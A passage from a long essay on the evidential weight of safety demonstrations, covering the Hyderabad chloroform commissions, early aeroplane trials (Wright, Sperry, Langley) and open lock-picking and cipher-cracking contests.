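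The commissioners ended with fourteen rules. The patient should lie flat in loose clothing, and the doctor should use an open cone rather than a fitted mask and be guided "entirely by the respiration". They had no doubt that anyone who followed the rules could give chloroform in any operation with "absolute safety".

### Hearts that stopped first

The commissioners had said that chloroform never causes sudden death by stopping the heart, however concentrated it is. One genuine exception would refute that claim, and other experimenters had already found several.

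A British Medical Association committee had reported the most instructive animal trial ten years earlier. McKendrick, Coats and Newman, in *Report on the Action of Anesthetics* (1880), held a cloth soaked in chloroform over a young retriever's nose and mouth for seventy seconds, much as a doctor would with a patient. The dog's blood pressure collapsed and its heart almost stopped, with nine seconds between two beats, but it kept breathing. Its breathing stopped only later, after the heart had resumed some feeble beats. The experimenters revived the dog by pressing on its chest. They pointed out that if it had died, an observer would have blamed the breathing, although the heart had failed first.

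In other animals they opened the chest and watched the heart while a pump ventilated the lungs. Chloroform almost stopped some rabbits' hearts within a minute, whereas an hour of ether had no visible effect. Surgeons don't give chloroform by pumping air saturated with the vapour into the lungs, so this was a poor imitation of an operation, but it showed that chloroform could damage the heart independently of suffocation.

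Between 1888 and 1890 John MacWilliam of Aberdeen gave chloroform to 75 animals, mostly cats, and found that it weakened and stretched the heart, which sometimes failed before the breathing did. In *The Cause of Death from Chloroform* (1890), Wood and Hare printed the trace of a dog in Philadelphia that inhaled chloroform and kept breathing for two minutes after its heart stopped. Other traces showed the heart outlasting the breathing by two minutes, so they concluded that chloroform could kill by stopping either one first. They argued that repeated observations in America of the heart stopping first could not be outweighed by a failure to observe it in India.

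Lawrie replied that his critics had used too few animals. The Glasgow researchers had used fewer than half a dozen and MacWilliam only 75, while the Hyderabad researchers had used 565 and had not understood how to give chloroform safely until their 148th pressure experiment. This would be a good reply in an argument about frequency, but it doesn't defend a claim of "never". He also challenged his critics to produce a dangerously stretched heart in any animal whose breathing stayed regular. This claim was narrower than the one in the report and less useful, because frightened patients struggle and hold their breath.

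Brunton had a better answer because he questioned whether the American exceptions were genuine, which they had to be to refute anything. The *Discussion on Anæsthetics in the Therapeutic Section of the British Medical Association* (1891) records him telling a meeting in Bournemouth that the commissioners had obtained similar traces and been puzzled by them, then found that blood had clotted in the tube between the artery and the gauge. When they removed the clot, the heartbeat reappeared.

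A clot in the tube might explain a line that goes flat and stays flat. It does not explain the Glasgow retriever's trace well, because that trace shows the beats slowing, then returning one by one and climbing back towards normal pressure, with no mention of anyone clearing the tube. A clot also cannot explain hearts that people watched stop in an open chest.

Wood and Hare suggested that India's climate might have made its dogs' breathing unusually sensitive. Buxton thought that experimenters who saw only the breathing fail had kept the vapour too weak to stop the heart. Buxton's explanation cannot be complete, since in one of the first commission's four series the dogs breathed concentrated chloroform with no air mixed in.

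### What 565 animals could exclude

Buxton also argued from numbers, estimating that chloroform killed one patient in every 2,500 or 3,000 and that only some of those deaths began in the heart. By the rule of three, 565 animals without an exception put the rate of exceptions below about 1 in 188. If heart failure struck one animal in 2,500, a series of 565 would still contain no cases 80% of the time. The result therefore favoured "never" over "once in 2,500" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

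The commissioners could fairly have answered that they had deliberately given most of their animals lethal doses and had revived many of the dogs repeatedly. If an overdose usually stopped the heart first, they would have seen it. The trials were much weaker evidence about dangers other than overdose.

The commissioners also failed to observe some of their own animals' deaths properly. They blamed these "accidental" deaths on neglect of the breathing or on reckless dosing of animals that struggled, but Buxton suspected that in some of them a strong dose had stopped the heart. There is no record to show whether he was right, so the finding that breathing always stopped first applies only to the deaths the commissioners observed.

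Edward Embley, an anaesthetist in Melbourne, noticed a larger gap in the pressure traces. Another article called *Chloroform Administration* (1902) quotes his remark that the commission's dogs had generally gone under "in a box" before anyone connected them to the instruments. Although the traces looked complete, most therefore missed the first few minutes, when doctors most feared that a patient's heart might stop without warning. In one nineteenth-century table, 54 of the 121 chloroform deaths came before the operation had started.

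Knowing which organ stopped first was also less useful than it appeared. Gaskell and Shore (1893, in Fink, *Selected Studies of the Nineteenth Century in Physiology and Pharmacology*) repeated one of the Hyderabad experiments by injecting chloroform into a vein, and got the same result. The heartbeat weakened until it no longer showed on the trace, the breathing stopped some time later, and the heart was sometimes still fluttering when they opened the chest. By the commission's test, the breathing had stopped first. Gaskell and Shore called it death by heart failure, because the brain, short of blood, had stopped driving the breathing. Leonard Hill's *The Causation of Chloroform Syncope* (1899) supported them with an experiment in which raising the blood pressure restarted the breathing.

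In 1892 Hare, who had earlier joined Wood in attacking the commission, agreed to carry out a third study. He and a colleague reported to Lawrie and the Nizam's government in *A Study of the Influence of Chloroform upon the Respiration and Circulation* (1893) that chloroform kills healthy animals through its effect on breathing. They made an exception for diseased hearts and warned doctors not to ignore the circulation. An editorial in an Atlanta medical journal, *Report of the Third Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* (1893), described the question as "practically settled" in Lawrie's favour.

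### Counting patients

Harsant, a surgeon in Bristol, decided that he had to rely on experience with patients because physiologists were so divided. He collected the best counts he could find, taking his national and international totals from a compilation by Lyman.

| Source of the count | Chloroform | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| Lyman's compilation | 84 deaths in 492,235 (1 in 5,860) | 6 deaths in 99,255 (1 in 16,542) |
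| St Bartholomew's Hospital, London | 12 deaths in 17,666 (1 in 1,472) | 1 death in 7,493 |
| Western Infirmary, Glasgow | 5 deaths in 12,000 (1 in 2,400) | no figure |
| Bristol Royal Infirmary | 3 deaths in 5,902 (1 in 1,967), including mixtures with ether | 1 death in 704 |
| Lawrie and Syme | no deaths in 45,000 | no figure |

In Lyman's totals, chloroform was 2.8 times as deadly as ether. If ether had killed at chloroform's rate, about 17 of the 99,255 ether patients would have died. The chance of six or fewer deaths would then be roughly 1 in 500, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. But Americans mostly used ether, while Scots, Germans and British doctors in India mostly used chloroform, so the gap could partly reflect differences in patients, operations or record-keeping.

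Comparing ether and chloroform within one hospital removes some of those differences, but the numbers are very small. At St Bartholomew's, chloroform looks five times as deadly as ether, but two more ether deaths would have cut that ratio to 1.7. In Bristol, ether looks worse only because of the death of a man of 24, who had woken up and chatted to the other patients for half an hour before he turned blue and died. Harsant told the Bournemouth meeting about an ether death, apparently the same one, that he blamed on a faint. Without it, Bristol had no deaths in 704 ether cases, which excludes only rates above about 1 in 235. Harsant's count of chloroform deaths included a man with a strangulated hernia who had vomited two quarts of fluid and had food in his windpipe.

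The hospital rates for chloroform are also two to four times as high as Lyman's, and Lyman himself considered his ratios barely better than guesswork. Many deaths were never reported in print. Andrews (1867), in *Ratio of Deaths from Chloroform*, found London surgeons relying on a handbook that put the risk at one in 17,000, and one surgeon told him that chloroform was safer than a railway journey. The handbook's author, Sansom, had used reports from provincial hospitals and left out London hospitals, including his own. Andrews visited fourteen hospitals in London and Liverpool, where staff recalled 24 deaths in 83,059 administrations, or one in 3,461. Eight provincial hospitals, apparently the source of Sansom's figure, had six deaths in their next 7,500 cases.

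Wood and Hare explained why the unreported deaths would tend to be chloroform deaths. A death under ether was rare enough to earn the surgeon a place in the textbooks, and nobody would blame him for it, whereas deaths under chloroform were common and half his colleagues would hold one against him, so he kept quiet. Between them, Wood and Hare knew of three unreported chloroform deaths. If they were right about the motive, the true gap between ether and chloroform was wider than the published one.

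The Lancet also paid for a survey of hospitals in Britain and abroad, which Buxton analysed. Chloroform again had proportionately more deaths than any other agent, and in most fatal cases the staff said the heart had failed before the breathing. The Hyderabad experimenters had seen the reverse every time, though hospital staff trying to save a dying patient could not reliably tell which had stopped first when the gap was only a few seconds.

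### Forty-five thousand patients without a death

Lawrie's strongest evidence was his own practice. If chloroform killed one patient in 5,860, he and Syme should have had between seven and eight deaths in 45,000 cases. The chance of having none is:

(1 − 1/5,860)⁴⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0005

That is a chance of about 1 in 2,200. People tend to quote the surgeon with the best record, but even among roughly 1,500 surgeons with this many patients each, there would be only an even chance that one of them would be so lucky.

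Something other than luck was probably involved, and technique is a reasonable candidate. Lawrie's students used an open cone that let in plenty of air, and they constantly watched the patient's breathing, which all sides agreed was the most common source of danger. If the rules made the difference, deaths should have fallen after the Lancet published them. George Eastes, a London doctor, said at Bournemouth that the death rate had, if anything, risen. But he gave no figures, and could not have known how many doctors had followed the rules.

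Eastes attributed Lawrie's record to his patients, who differed from Europeans in diet and climate. A Mr Neve, who had worked in several parts of India, told the same meeting that he had seen 4,000 administrations without a death. His report adds little evidence, because at a rate of one death in 5,860 administrations, about half of all series of 4,000 would include no deaths.

The record also depends on what Lawrie and Syme counted as a death from chloroform. Brunton insisted on separating deaths caused by chloroform from deaths that happened during its use, since patients had died of shock on the operating table before anaesthetics existed. The distinction is valid, but each doctor decided for himself which deaths chloroform had caused. A doctor who was certain that chloroform never harmed the heart would naturally look for another cause when a patient's heart stopped. The number of cases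 also looks like an estimate, because in 1889 Lawrie had claimed 40,000 or 50,000 under his own supervision alone.

Even if the count is exactly right, 45,000 cases without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 1 in 15,000, slightly worse than Lyman's figure for ether. Such a record is also a guide to the future only if conditions stay the same. The German surgeon Bardeleben had seen chloroform given more than 30,000 times without a death before he saw four deaths among 1,200 patients in 1876.

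The promise of absolute safety also meant that no death could count against chloroform, because every death would prove that somebody had been careless. The Lancet had written that, with due care, doctors could avoid chloroform deaths "with certainty". Wood and Hare replied that every such death would then be the surgeon's fault and perhaps a case of manslaughter. Their list of surgeons who had lost patients this way included Simpson.

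### The danger of too little chloroform

Alfred Goodman Levy, a London anaesthetist, found the missing cause in animal experiments published from 1911. Under light chloroform, the heart's main chambers could suddenly quiver instead of beating and so pump no blood, a condition called ventricular fibrillation. Adrenaline, a hormone the body releases in fear and pain, could trigger this in a heart that chloroform had made sensitive. In *Chloroform anaesthesia*, Levy (1922) concluded that light chloroform given on and off was more dangerous than an overdose or suffocation.

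This explained much that had puzzled earlier doctors. Snow had noticed in 1852 that the people who died were healthier than the average patient, and that most had come for minor operations. Such patients were likely to get a small dose and to be awake enough to feel afraid. McKendrick and colleagues had recorded a warning sign in 1880. Before the experiment with the cloth, their retriever's blood pressure was nearly normal after about two minutes without chloroform, then suddenly fell to zero. MacWilliam had done pioneering work on fibrillation in 1887 but, as Fink notes, did not connect it with chloroform.

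The Hyderabad experimenters concentrated on the wrong conditions. They starved their animals, diseased their hearts and gave them far too much chloroform, which made the trials seem more severe than any operation. The danger lay in giving a small, interrupted dose to a frightened animal, and most of the dogs had passed through that stage in the box. This may partly explain Lawrie's good record. His rules required doctors to wait until the patient was fully under before cutting, and then not to let him come round halfway. If that protected his patients, he had not suspected the reason. Neve had come closer at Bournemouth, when he said that many deaths came from giving too little chloroform.

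Anaesthetists were slow to accept Levy's findings. According to the historian Christopher Lawrence, laboratory scientists and their allies in medicine were the first to acclaim them, and doctors went on using chloroform until the 1950s. A doctor who gave as little chloroform as he could, and took the cloth away whenever the patient worried him, might cause the death he was trying to prevent. In a letter to the British Medical Journal, Levy called operations under light chloroform "unjustifiable".

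## Early aviation: altered machines and hands-off flights

The doctors at Hyderabad chose their own tests and judged the results themselves. In December 1907 the United States Army, which wanted to buy an aeroplane, published its tests in advance and invited builders to attempt them. Orville and Wilbur Wright passed in 1909, after a crash that killed an Army officer. By 1914 inventors were taking their hands off the controls to show that an aeroplane could balance itself, and a rival of the Wrights was making short hops in a rebuilt wreck to show that someone else could have flown before they did.

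### A buyer's terms

The U.S. Army's *Signal Corps Specification No. 486* (1907) required a flying machine to stay in the air for an hour, under control throughout, and land fit to fly again at once. In a separate test, it had to average at least 36 miles an hour over a measured course, flown both with and against the wind. Builders had three attempts at each test and 30 days to finish, and the Army would pay nothing until the machine had passed. A builder would get his full price for a speed of 40 miles an hour, 10% more for each extra mile an hour up to 44, and half at 36.

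According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003), the Army received 41 bids. It gave contracts to the Wrights, who bid $25,000, and to Augustus Herring, who bid $20,000 without having a powered aeroplane and never delivered one.

Fixing the terms beforehand made a pass stronger evidence. Hidden attempts made it almost impossible to tell a bad machine that passes one attempt in five from a good one that passes 99 in 100. With three attempts at each test that everybody knows about, the bad machine has about a 49% chance of passing one test and a 24% chance of passing both. The good machine is about four times as likely to pass both. The Army had also written down its minimum speed, so nobody could decide after a slow flight that 35 miles an hour was good enough.

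### Thirteen flights and a new pair of propellers

Orville Wright brought a machine to Fort Myer, Virginia, in August 1908 and began with practice flights. The log in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *1908 Fort Myer, Va* lists 13 of them between 3 and 12 September, totaling about six hours and twenty minutes. Four lasted more than an hour. Thirteen flights without a serious crash rule out only crash rates above about one in five, though spectators who saw them all might have felt confident.

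Orville took Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge up on the fourteenth flight, on 17 September. After about four minutes a propeller broke, the tail stopped responding and the machine dived into the ground. Selfridge died that evening, the first person killed in a powered aeroplane crash. Orville spent seven weeks in hospital.

The 13 earlier flights had not tested the propellers that failed, because Orville had fitted them that day. They were about nine feet across, roughly four inches longer than the old pair, and he wanted them for the speed trial. The Army's price scale rewarded speed but offered no similar reward for strength.

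In a letter of June 1909, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote that in workshop tests the Wrights' propeller blades had withstood more than twice the strain of flight. But he had applied the load through a small block in the middle of the blade's hollow side, which kept the wood from flattening and splitting. In flight, air presses on the whole blade. One blade split in the air and lost its thrust, and the lopsided pull caused a vibration that made the opposite blade hit a wire bracing the tail. As with the overdosed animals at Hyderabad, a test more severe than ordinary use had missed a failure that ordinary use caused. Wilbur thought he should have run a single propeller at the engine's full power.

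This was an interested party's account of his own accident. Chanute, an engineer who had watched the flight, thought the wood was brittle, and the officer who led the investigation believed that vibration had driven the propeller into the wire before anything broke. Wilbur's best evidence was that the split blade had no mark of a blow. He also blamed himself for the inadequate test.

### What the Army learned in 1909

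After the crash, the War Department extended the 30-day limit by nine months. The Signal Corps was hardly a neutral judge. Bradsher (2019), in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*, quotes its chief complaining that Germany and France were well ahead. But the speed and endurance requirements did not change, even though a keen buyer might have been most tempted to relax them.

On 27 July 1909 Orville Wright flew for 1 hour, 12 minutes and 40 seconds with a passenger. For the speed test, Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois laid out a ten-mile course from Fort Myer to a hill outside Alexandria and back, over woods and valleys with nowhere to land. UPI (1909) called this the most dangerous flight anyone had attempted in a heavier-than-air machine.

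The Army had chosen the course, but the Wrights could choose the passenger and wait for better weather. They picked Foulois, who later learned that being short and light had helped him get the seat. On 28 July a crosswind prevented the flight, disappointing a crowd of more than 15,000 that included President Taft, and a storm prevented it the next evening. Orville flew on 30 July and averaged 42.583 miles an hour, which brought the price to $30,000. The flight proved that the machine could average that speed with a small passenger in favorable weather. Readers of the specification could allow for both advantages because they knew what it required and what it left to the Wrights.

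The Army learned much less about safety. Its specification asked for a device to allow a safe descent if the engine or propellers failed, but neither official flight included such a failure. The machine was the Army's only aeroplane for nearly two years, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer* records that the Army retired it by March 1911, after several crashes and repairs. According to McDaniel's *1912-1913 Wright Model C*, the Army gave up pushers, aeroplanes with the propeller behind the pilot, in late 1914 because several pilots had died in later Wright and Curtiss models.

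The Army got the speed and endurance it had paid for, so none of this means that the Wrights had cheated it. Testing a requirement about crashes would have taken a much longer trial. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one flight in 100 would end in a crash takes about 300 crash-free flights.

### Orville Wright's stabiliser

Early pilots had to correct their machines constantly, and several inventors tried to build a device to do it for them. Orville Wright patented an automatic stabiliser in October 1913. On 31 December he made 17 flights near Dayton, Ohio, for a committee of the Aero Club of America. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists the committee's members as a Dayton dentist, a Dayton optometrist and an aeronautical engineer from New York. Wright State University Libraries' *Wright Model E Flyer & the Collier Trophy* (2013) describes the last flight, in which he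 made seven turns in a row with his hands off the controls. The performance won him the Collier Trophy, an annual award for achievement in aeronautics.

Wright said that the device would make aeroplanes "absolutely fool-proof". The Spectator (1914) was inclined to believe him because his earlier statements had always stayed well within what he had achieved. His record was a sensible reason to trust him, but this claim went well beyond what he had just demonstrated. Seventeen good flights rule out only failure rates above about one in six. More importantly, a fool-proof machine has to be safe with an incompetent pilot, and the pilot on these flights was one of the most experienced in the world and could take back the controls whenever he liked.

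*The Wright Automatic Stabilizer for Aeroplanes*, published in Scientific American on 3 January 1914, weighed the device's "merits and faults" and discussed how the actual stabiliser differed from the one in the patent. A gyroscopic rival soon overtook the Wright device.

### Lawrence Sperry over the Seine

Lawrence Sperry, the 21-year-old son of an American manufacturer of ships' gyrocompasses, built the rival device. A fast-spinning wheel resists tilting, so a gyroscope keeps its direction while the aeroplane moves around it. Sperry used four gyroscopes, spinning at 7,000 revolutions a minute and powered by a small wind-driven generator. When one wing dropped, the change in angle between the gyroscopes and the airframe opened a valve. Compressed air then pushed a piston that moved the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aeroplane, until the wings were level. A similar linkage corrected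 the nose when it rose or fell. The apparatus weighed about 40 pounds.

On 18 June 1914, Sperry demonstrated the gyroscopic stabilizer at an aeroplane safety competition on the Seine near Paris. He flew a Curtiss flying boat past the grandstands with both arms in the air. Then his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed out along the wing while Sperry kept his hands off the controls. The fullest account, William Scheck's 2004 Aviation History article on HistoryNet, puts Cachin about seven feet from the fuselage.

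Sperry's raised arms were weaker evidence than they looked. The pilot of a Curtiss machine worked the ailerons with a yoke around his shoulders, so Sperry could have balanced it with his hands up. Scheck writes that Sperry had slipped out of the yoke, but spectators on the bank would have had trouble seeing that. A well-balanced aeroplane may also fly straight past a grandstand in calm air without any correction.

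Cachin's walk was a better test. A 150-pound man standing seven feet out produces a moment of about 1,050 foot-pounds, and the aeroplane will roll towards him unless something counteracts it. *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), a presidential address to the Royal Institute of Navigation, adds that spectators could see the ailerons moving to compensate for his weight. If Sperry was out of the yoke, the device was moving the ailerons.

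The demonstration tested only balance after a shifted load, on a sunny day, over a few short passes. Rough weather might have thrown the aeroplane about faster than the pistons could respond. Levelling the wings could not restart a dead engine, and the demonstration did not show whether the gyroscopes would still run properly after a year of use. To prevent stalls, Sperry's device also had an airspeed sensor that put the nose down when the aeroplane flew too slowly for its wings to hold it up. The 1985 address reports that he demonstrated this too, though at a moment he chose.

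The crowd also had no way of knowing about the trials in California. Patrick Bellinger, a Navy officer, tended to grab the controls when the device seemed slow. During one trial he made himself wait, but he waited too long and the aeroplane flew into the water. Both men were soaked but unhurt. Sperry fixed most of the faults and rehearsed the walk on the wing before he left for France.

### How the story grew

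Two newspaper reports from June 1914 confirm the outline. *Control of the Air* (1914), in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post, carried a cable from Paris in which the president of the National Aerial League called the trial a complete success. According to the cable, the pilot had raised his arms and a passenger had walked on the wings at 60 miles an hour. The Press Association's *Safety in the Air* gave the same details. Both reports repeat the president's statement, so they count as one source, and he was also one of the judges.

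Scheck describes a third pass in which Sperry joined Cachin on the wings and left the pilot's seat empty. Neither newspaper mentions this, nor does the 1985 address. A cable of a few dozen words could easily have left it out, although an empty seat would be an odd omission. It may have happened, but there is much less evidence for it than for the walk.

Scheck also writes that the device took off and landed by itself with a French officer aboard, which would be remarkable for 1914.

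According to Time's later report, *Gyroscopic Stabilizer*, a Sperry device kept a Ford airliner level through wind and fog, but the pilot still handled take-offs and landings.

Some accounts also exaggerate the prize. Scheck says Sperry won first prize, and an FAA newsletter, ESC's *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot*, says he won first place. The competition offered 400,000 francs for an invention that would make flying safe, but the jury decided that no entry deserved it and gave nine smaller awards instead. Sperry's company received the largest, 50,000 francs, so the judges thought his device was the best entry but well short of what they had asked for.

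Others were less careful. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* quotes the aviation writer William Cathcart, who declared that the human factor could now be "entirely eliminated". The French tested the stabiliser during the First World War and found it too heavy. It also hindered the sudden manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat, a fault that no display of steady flight could have revealed.

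Sperry's approach eventually succeeded. In 1933 Wiley Post fell asleep over the Canadian Rockies while flying alone around the world, and a prototype Sperry automatic pilot kept his aeroplane straight and level. Sperry had died ten years earlier after flying into fog over the English Channel. Scheck suggests the cause was mechanical failure or a navigational error, neither of which a stabiliser can prevent.

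### Langley's machine flies, briefly

Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, tried twice in late 1903 to launch a full-size aeroplane from a houseboat. It fell into the Potomac both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk. Langley blamed the launching gear and maintained that the aeroplane itself had never had a chance to fly.

His successor, Charles Walcott, decided in 1914 to find out, and hired Glenn Curtiss to do it. An appeals court had ruled that January that Curtiss was infringing the Wrights' patent. If Curtiss could show that an earlier machine had been capable of flight, he might be able to argue for a narrower patent. The Smithsonian's official observer, Albert Zahm, had been an expert witness for Curtiss in the same case.

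Curtiss put the machine on floats and tried it on a lake at Hammondsport, New York, on 28 May and 2 June. According to *The Flight of the Langley Aerodrome*, the first hop covered 150 feet, too far out for the photographers, so he invited the press back and placed them better. The longest hop with Langley's engine lasted about five seconds. Scientific American nevertheless reported that the frame, engine, propellers, wings and controls were "just as Langley left them", and that Langley had invented the first machine capable of prolonged flight with a person aboard.

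The Smithsonian eventually published a list of 35 differences in Abbot (1942), *The 1914 Tests of the Langley "Aerodrome"*. These are some of them:

| Part | Langley, 1903 | Curtiss, 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the wing's curve, as a fraction of its width | 1/12 | 1/18 |
| Front edge of the wing | Thin wire | Round spar at least an inch thick |
| Wing ribs | Hollow | Mostly solid laminated wood |
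| Posts holding the wing bracing | 28 to 31 inches ahead of the main spar | In line with the main spar |
| Sideways balance | Upward angle of the wings | The same, plus movable rudders |
| Ignition | Dry batteries | Magneto |
| Propellers | Langley's design | Reshaped like early Wright blades |
| Weight with pilot | 850 pounds | 1,170 pounds |

Zahm himself had sworn in an affidavit that the new system of sideways balance was the same in principle as the Wrights'. Curtiss was therefore using the Wrights' method of control in a machine meant to show that somebody had anticipated them.

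### What an altered machine can prove

Griffith Brewer, the Wrights' patent attorney in England, visited the lake in June and wrote to the New York Times. His questions, which *Patents and Politics* reproduces, were why the Smithsonian had not chosen an impartial person to run the test and why, if Langley's machine was practical, nobody had tried to fly it unaltered. Brewer also had a side in the dispute, but his questions were still good.

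A strengthened version of Langley's machine should have managed to leave the water if the original could have flown, but Curtiss's repairs could also have got it off the water if the original wings were too weak. The five-second hop was about equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it was almost no evidence that the original could fly. It was also too short to count as sustained flight.

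The short hops are not strong evidence against Langley either. His engine had deteriorated and gave only about 35 horsepower, compared with 52 in 1903, and the machine was 320 pounds heavier. Zahm blamed the floats for the poor performance. The following March, the team replaced them with skates and tried again on the frozen lake. The machine was still 145 pounds heavier than in 1903, and its best measured hop was 75 feet.

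Langley's Aerodrome flew properly in the autumn of 1914, for distances of up to 20 miles, but only after Curtiss's men had installed an 80-horsepower engine. Linda Hall Library's *The Return of Langley's Aerodrome* describes the flight of 17 September as a success without mentioning the new engine.

The most informative trial came in June 1915, when Zahm had one of the stronger rear supports replaced with a single post like Langley's. The rear wings folded up during the attempted take-off, much as they had in 1903. The machine failed even though its supporters had chosen the conditions and most of the other improvements were still in place. In 2004 two engineers at the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and concluded that the structure could not bear the loads of the 1903 launch.

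Curtiss was trying to show that the machine could fly, not that it was safe, so one genuine flight in its original form would have been enough. Safety demonstrations also depend on testing the right machine. If a maker strengthens a product before a crash test, viewers need a list of the changes to judge how far the result applies to those already in use. The public waited 28 years for such a list from Hammondsport, whereas the Central Electricity Generating Board's papers disclosed most of the equivalent facts about its flask.

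Meanwhile, the Smithsonian repeated its claim in several annual reports. It put Langley's machine in its museum in 1918 and later labelled it the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". Orville Wright sent the Kitty Hawk machine to London in 1928 in protest.

Charles Abbot, who became the Smithsonian's secretary that year, softened the label but did not publish the list of differences until 1942. Orville had compiled the list and approved Abbot's text before publication. Orville's stake in the dispute is less of a concern because he took many of the entries from Langley's published memoir and Zahm's affidavit, and the Smithsonian accepted his facts. Abbot regretted that the Smithsonian had hired a man who had lost a patent case to the Wrights, and that officials had mentioned only the changes needed for the floats. He said that the 1914 tests "did not warrant" the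 claim that Langley's machine could have flown, but he did not say that it could never have flown. The Kitty Hawk machine returned to the United States in 1948, some months after Orville's death.

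## Open challenges: from unpickable locks to AI jailbreak contests

In most of the displays described so far, the organiser chose who handled the product. Glenn Curtiss's own team flew Langley's machine, and an Edison employee ran most of Harold Brown's trials. An open challenge hands the product to outsiders and usually pays them to break it. One success proves that the product can be broken, but a challenge that nobody wins is harder to interpret, because either the product is strong or nobody good enough has tried.

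### The lock in Bramah's window

Joseph Bramah patented his lock in the 1780s. For decades his firm kept a padlock of this design in the window of its Piccadilly shop, with a notice promising 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who made an instrument that could open it. From 1818, a rival firm, Chubb, sold a "detector lock" that jammed if a picker lifted one of its levers too high, alerting the owner to the tampering. An 1851 newspaper report, reprinted in Cabinet (2006), said the British had considered both makes "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar".

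Few people had tested either lock. According to Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, only one person tried for Bramah's prize before 1851, a mechanic who failed in 1817 after a week. A convict on a prison ship tried to pick Chubb's lock for several weeks in 1824 and failed, as did two more challengers in the 1830s, one of whom had about seven hours. Charles Chubb set up the later contests to answer rumours that local locksmiths had picked his lock in private.

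Suppose one good locksmith in 20 could have picked Bramah's lock. A single challenger would fail 95% of the time, so his failure favours "unpickable" over "pickable" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. Sixty independent challengers, all failing, would raise the ratio to about 22. The number of years the lock spent in the window matters only because more people might have tried it in that time.

A man once advertised that he would pick Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and he succeeded almost every time. This account comes from an encyclopaedia article of about twenty years earlier, quoted in Hobbs and Dodd's 1853 book, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. The firm responded by adding false notches to the mechanism. The article's writer, who also explained the picking method, thought this had made the lock perfectly secure. The 200 guineas stayed unclaimed throughout,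 and a customer reading the notice in the window would not have learned that the locks had been picked or that the firm had changed them.

### Fifty-one hours with a padlock

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 representing the American lockmakers Day & Newell. He told a party of scientific men at the Crystal Palace that every lock made in Britain was easy to pick, and opened a Chubb lock in front of them within minutes. On 22 July he opened another Chubb lock, on the door of a vault in Westminster, before eleven witnesses. Opening it took him 25 minutes, and relocking it took seven more. He had invited Chubb's firm the day before, but it sent nobody.

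Chubb's defenders objected that the firm had not prepared this lock for a challenge. That made the result more worrying for a customer, who had also bought an ordinary lock for a real vault. The witnesses were not all neutral. One, Paul Hodge, had told London engineers the year before that people in New York would undertake to pick a Chubb lock. But another was a former secretary to the Board of Trade, and all the witnesses signed the same account.

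The trial of the Bramah lock was more formal. Three arbitrators, two of them English, had it enclosed in wood so that Hobbs could reach only the keyhole. They sealed up the key and gave him 30 days alone with the lock. He opened it on 23 August, after 51 hours of work over 16 days. A week later the original key still turned in it, and the arbitrators concluded that he had picked it fairly and without damage.

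Bramah's firm paid the £210 under protest. It complained that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that the arbitrators had waited too long to try the key, which left him time to repair any damage. He had also screwed part of his apparatus to the wood around the lock, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door unnoticed. The complaint about secrecy was reasonable, and an observer would have settled it. But Hobbs had locked and unlocked the padlock in front of the arbitrators, and internal damage would have been hard to repair through a keyhole.

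The firm later gave a different excuse. It said its staff had taken the padlock apart and found that it was about forty years old and worse than the locks the firm now sold, with iron sliders instead of steel, a barrel half the proper length, and a keyhole three times too large. If so, the lock in the window had never been a good sample of the product, and its long survival had told customers little about the locks they could buy. Hobbs and Dodd replied in their book that if the newer locks contained no new invention, it ought to be possible to pick them the same way. Hobbs was an interested party and had corrected the book's proofs himself, but another trial would answer the question without anyone having to trust him.

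The firm put an improved lock in the window with a new offer of 200 guineas, then took it down. Hobbs and Dodd imply that the firm withdrew the challenge because somebody had applied to try it. The firm said it had left the lock up for four months and removed it only because idle applicants were interrupting business.

Newell, the inventor of the American lock that Hobbs was selling, had tested his own locks more severely. He picked a rival's lock, then his own "unpickable" one, and designed a new lock as a result. In September 1851, a London locksmith called Garbutt tried to pick the new lock. The arbitrators first had it taken apart in front of him. He then had 30 days with it and failed. He was only one challenger, but he knew far more about the mechanism than anyone who had just looked at Bramah's lock through the window.

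### What the burglars did instead

The Great Exhibition's jury on locks doubted that a lock was insecure just because someone had picked it under conditions a thief could hardly ever obtain. Later evidence mostly supports the jury. The safe-maker George Price, whom Churchill quotes, made many enquiries in the 1850s and could not find one case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that two involved lock-picking.

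Thieves had easier methods than picking locks. In 1855 a gang stole gold from railway safes with Chubb locks after copying the original keys. In 1865 burglars at a jeweller's in Cornhill ignored the lock on the safe and forced the door open with metal wedges. Churchill argues that the contests may even have made matters worse, because they kept makers busy improving locks when they should have been strengthening safes.

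Hobbs had refuted the claim that nobody could pick these locks, but he had told customers very little about how often they would be robbed. Customers do not seem to have been put off. Chubb's trade roughly doubled in the ten years after Hobbs picked its lock, though the whole economy was also growing.

### Schneier's case against cracking contests

By the 1990s, software companies were offering prizes to anyone who could break their encryption. In December 1998, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* that these contests were a terrible way to demonstrate security, and he gave three reasons.

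His first was that the rules are usually unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, but many contests gave entrants only a scrambled message and kept the method hidden. In the 1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL ran a contest like this. Nobody won it, although cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly and agree that it was badly flawed.

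He also pointed out that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who spend 100 hours each may all try the same things, or have no idea what they are doing, so the total may not represent 1,000 hours of competent work.

The third reason was money. At $125 an hour, Schneier's conservative rate for 1998, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of an expert's time, and only if the expert wins. A mailing-list reply, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that some people who succeed will not say so, because they can gain more by waiting until the product is on sale.

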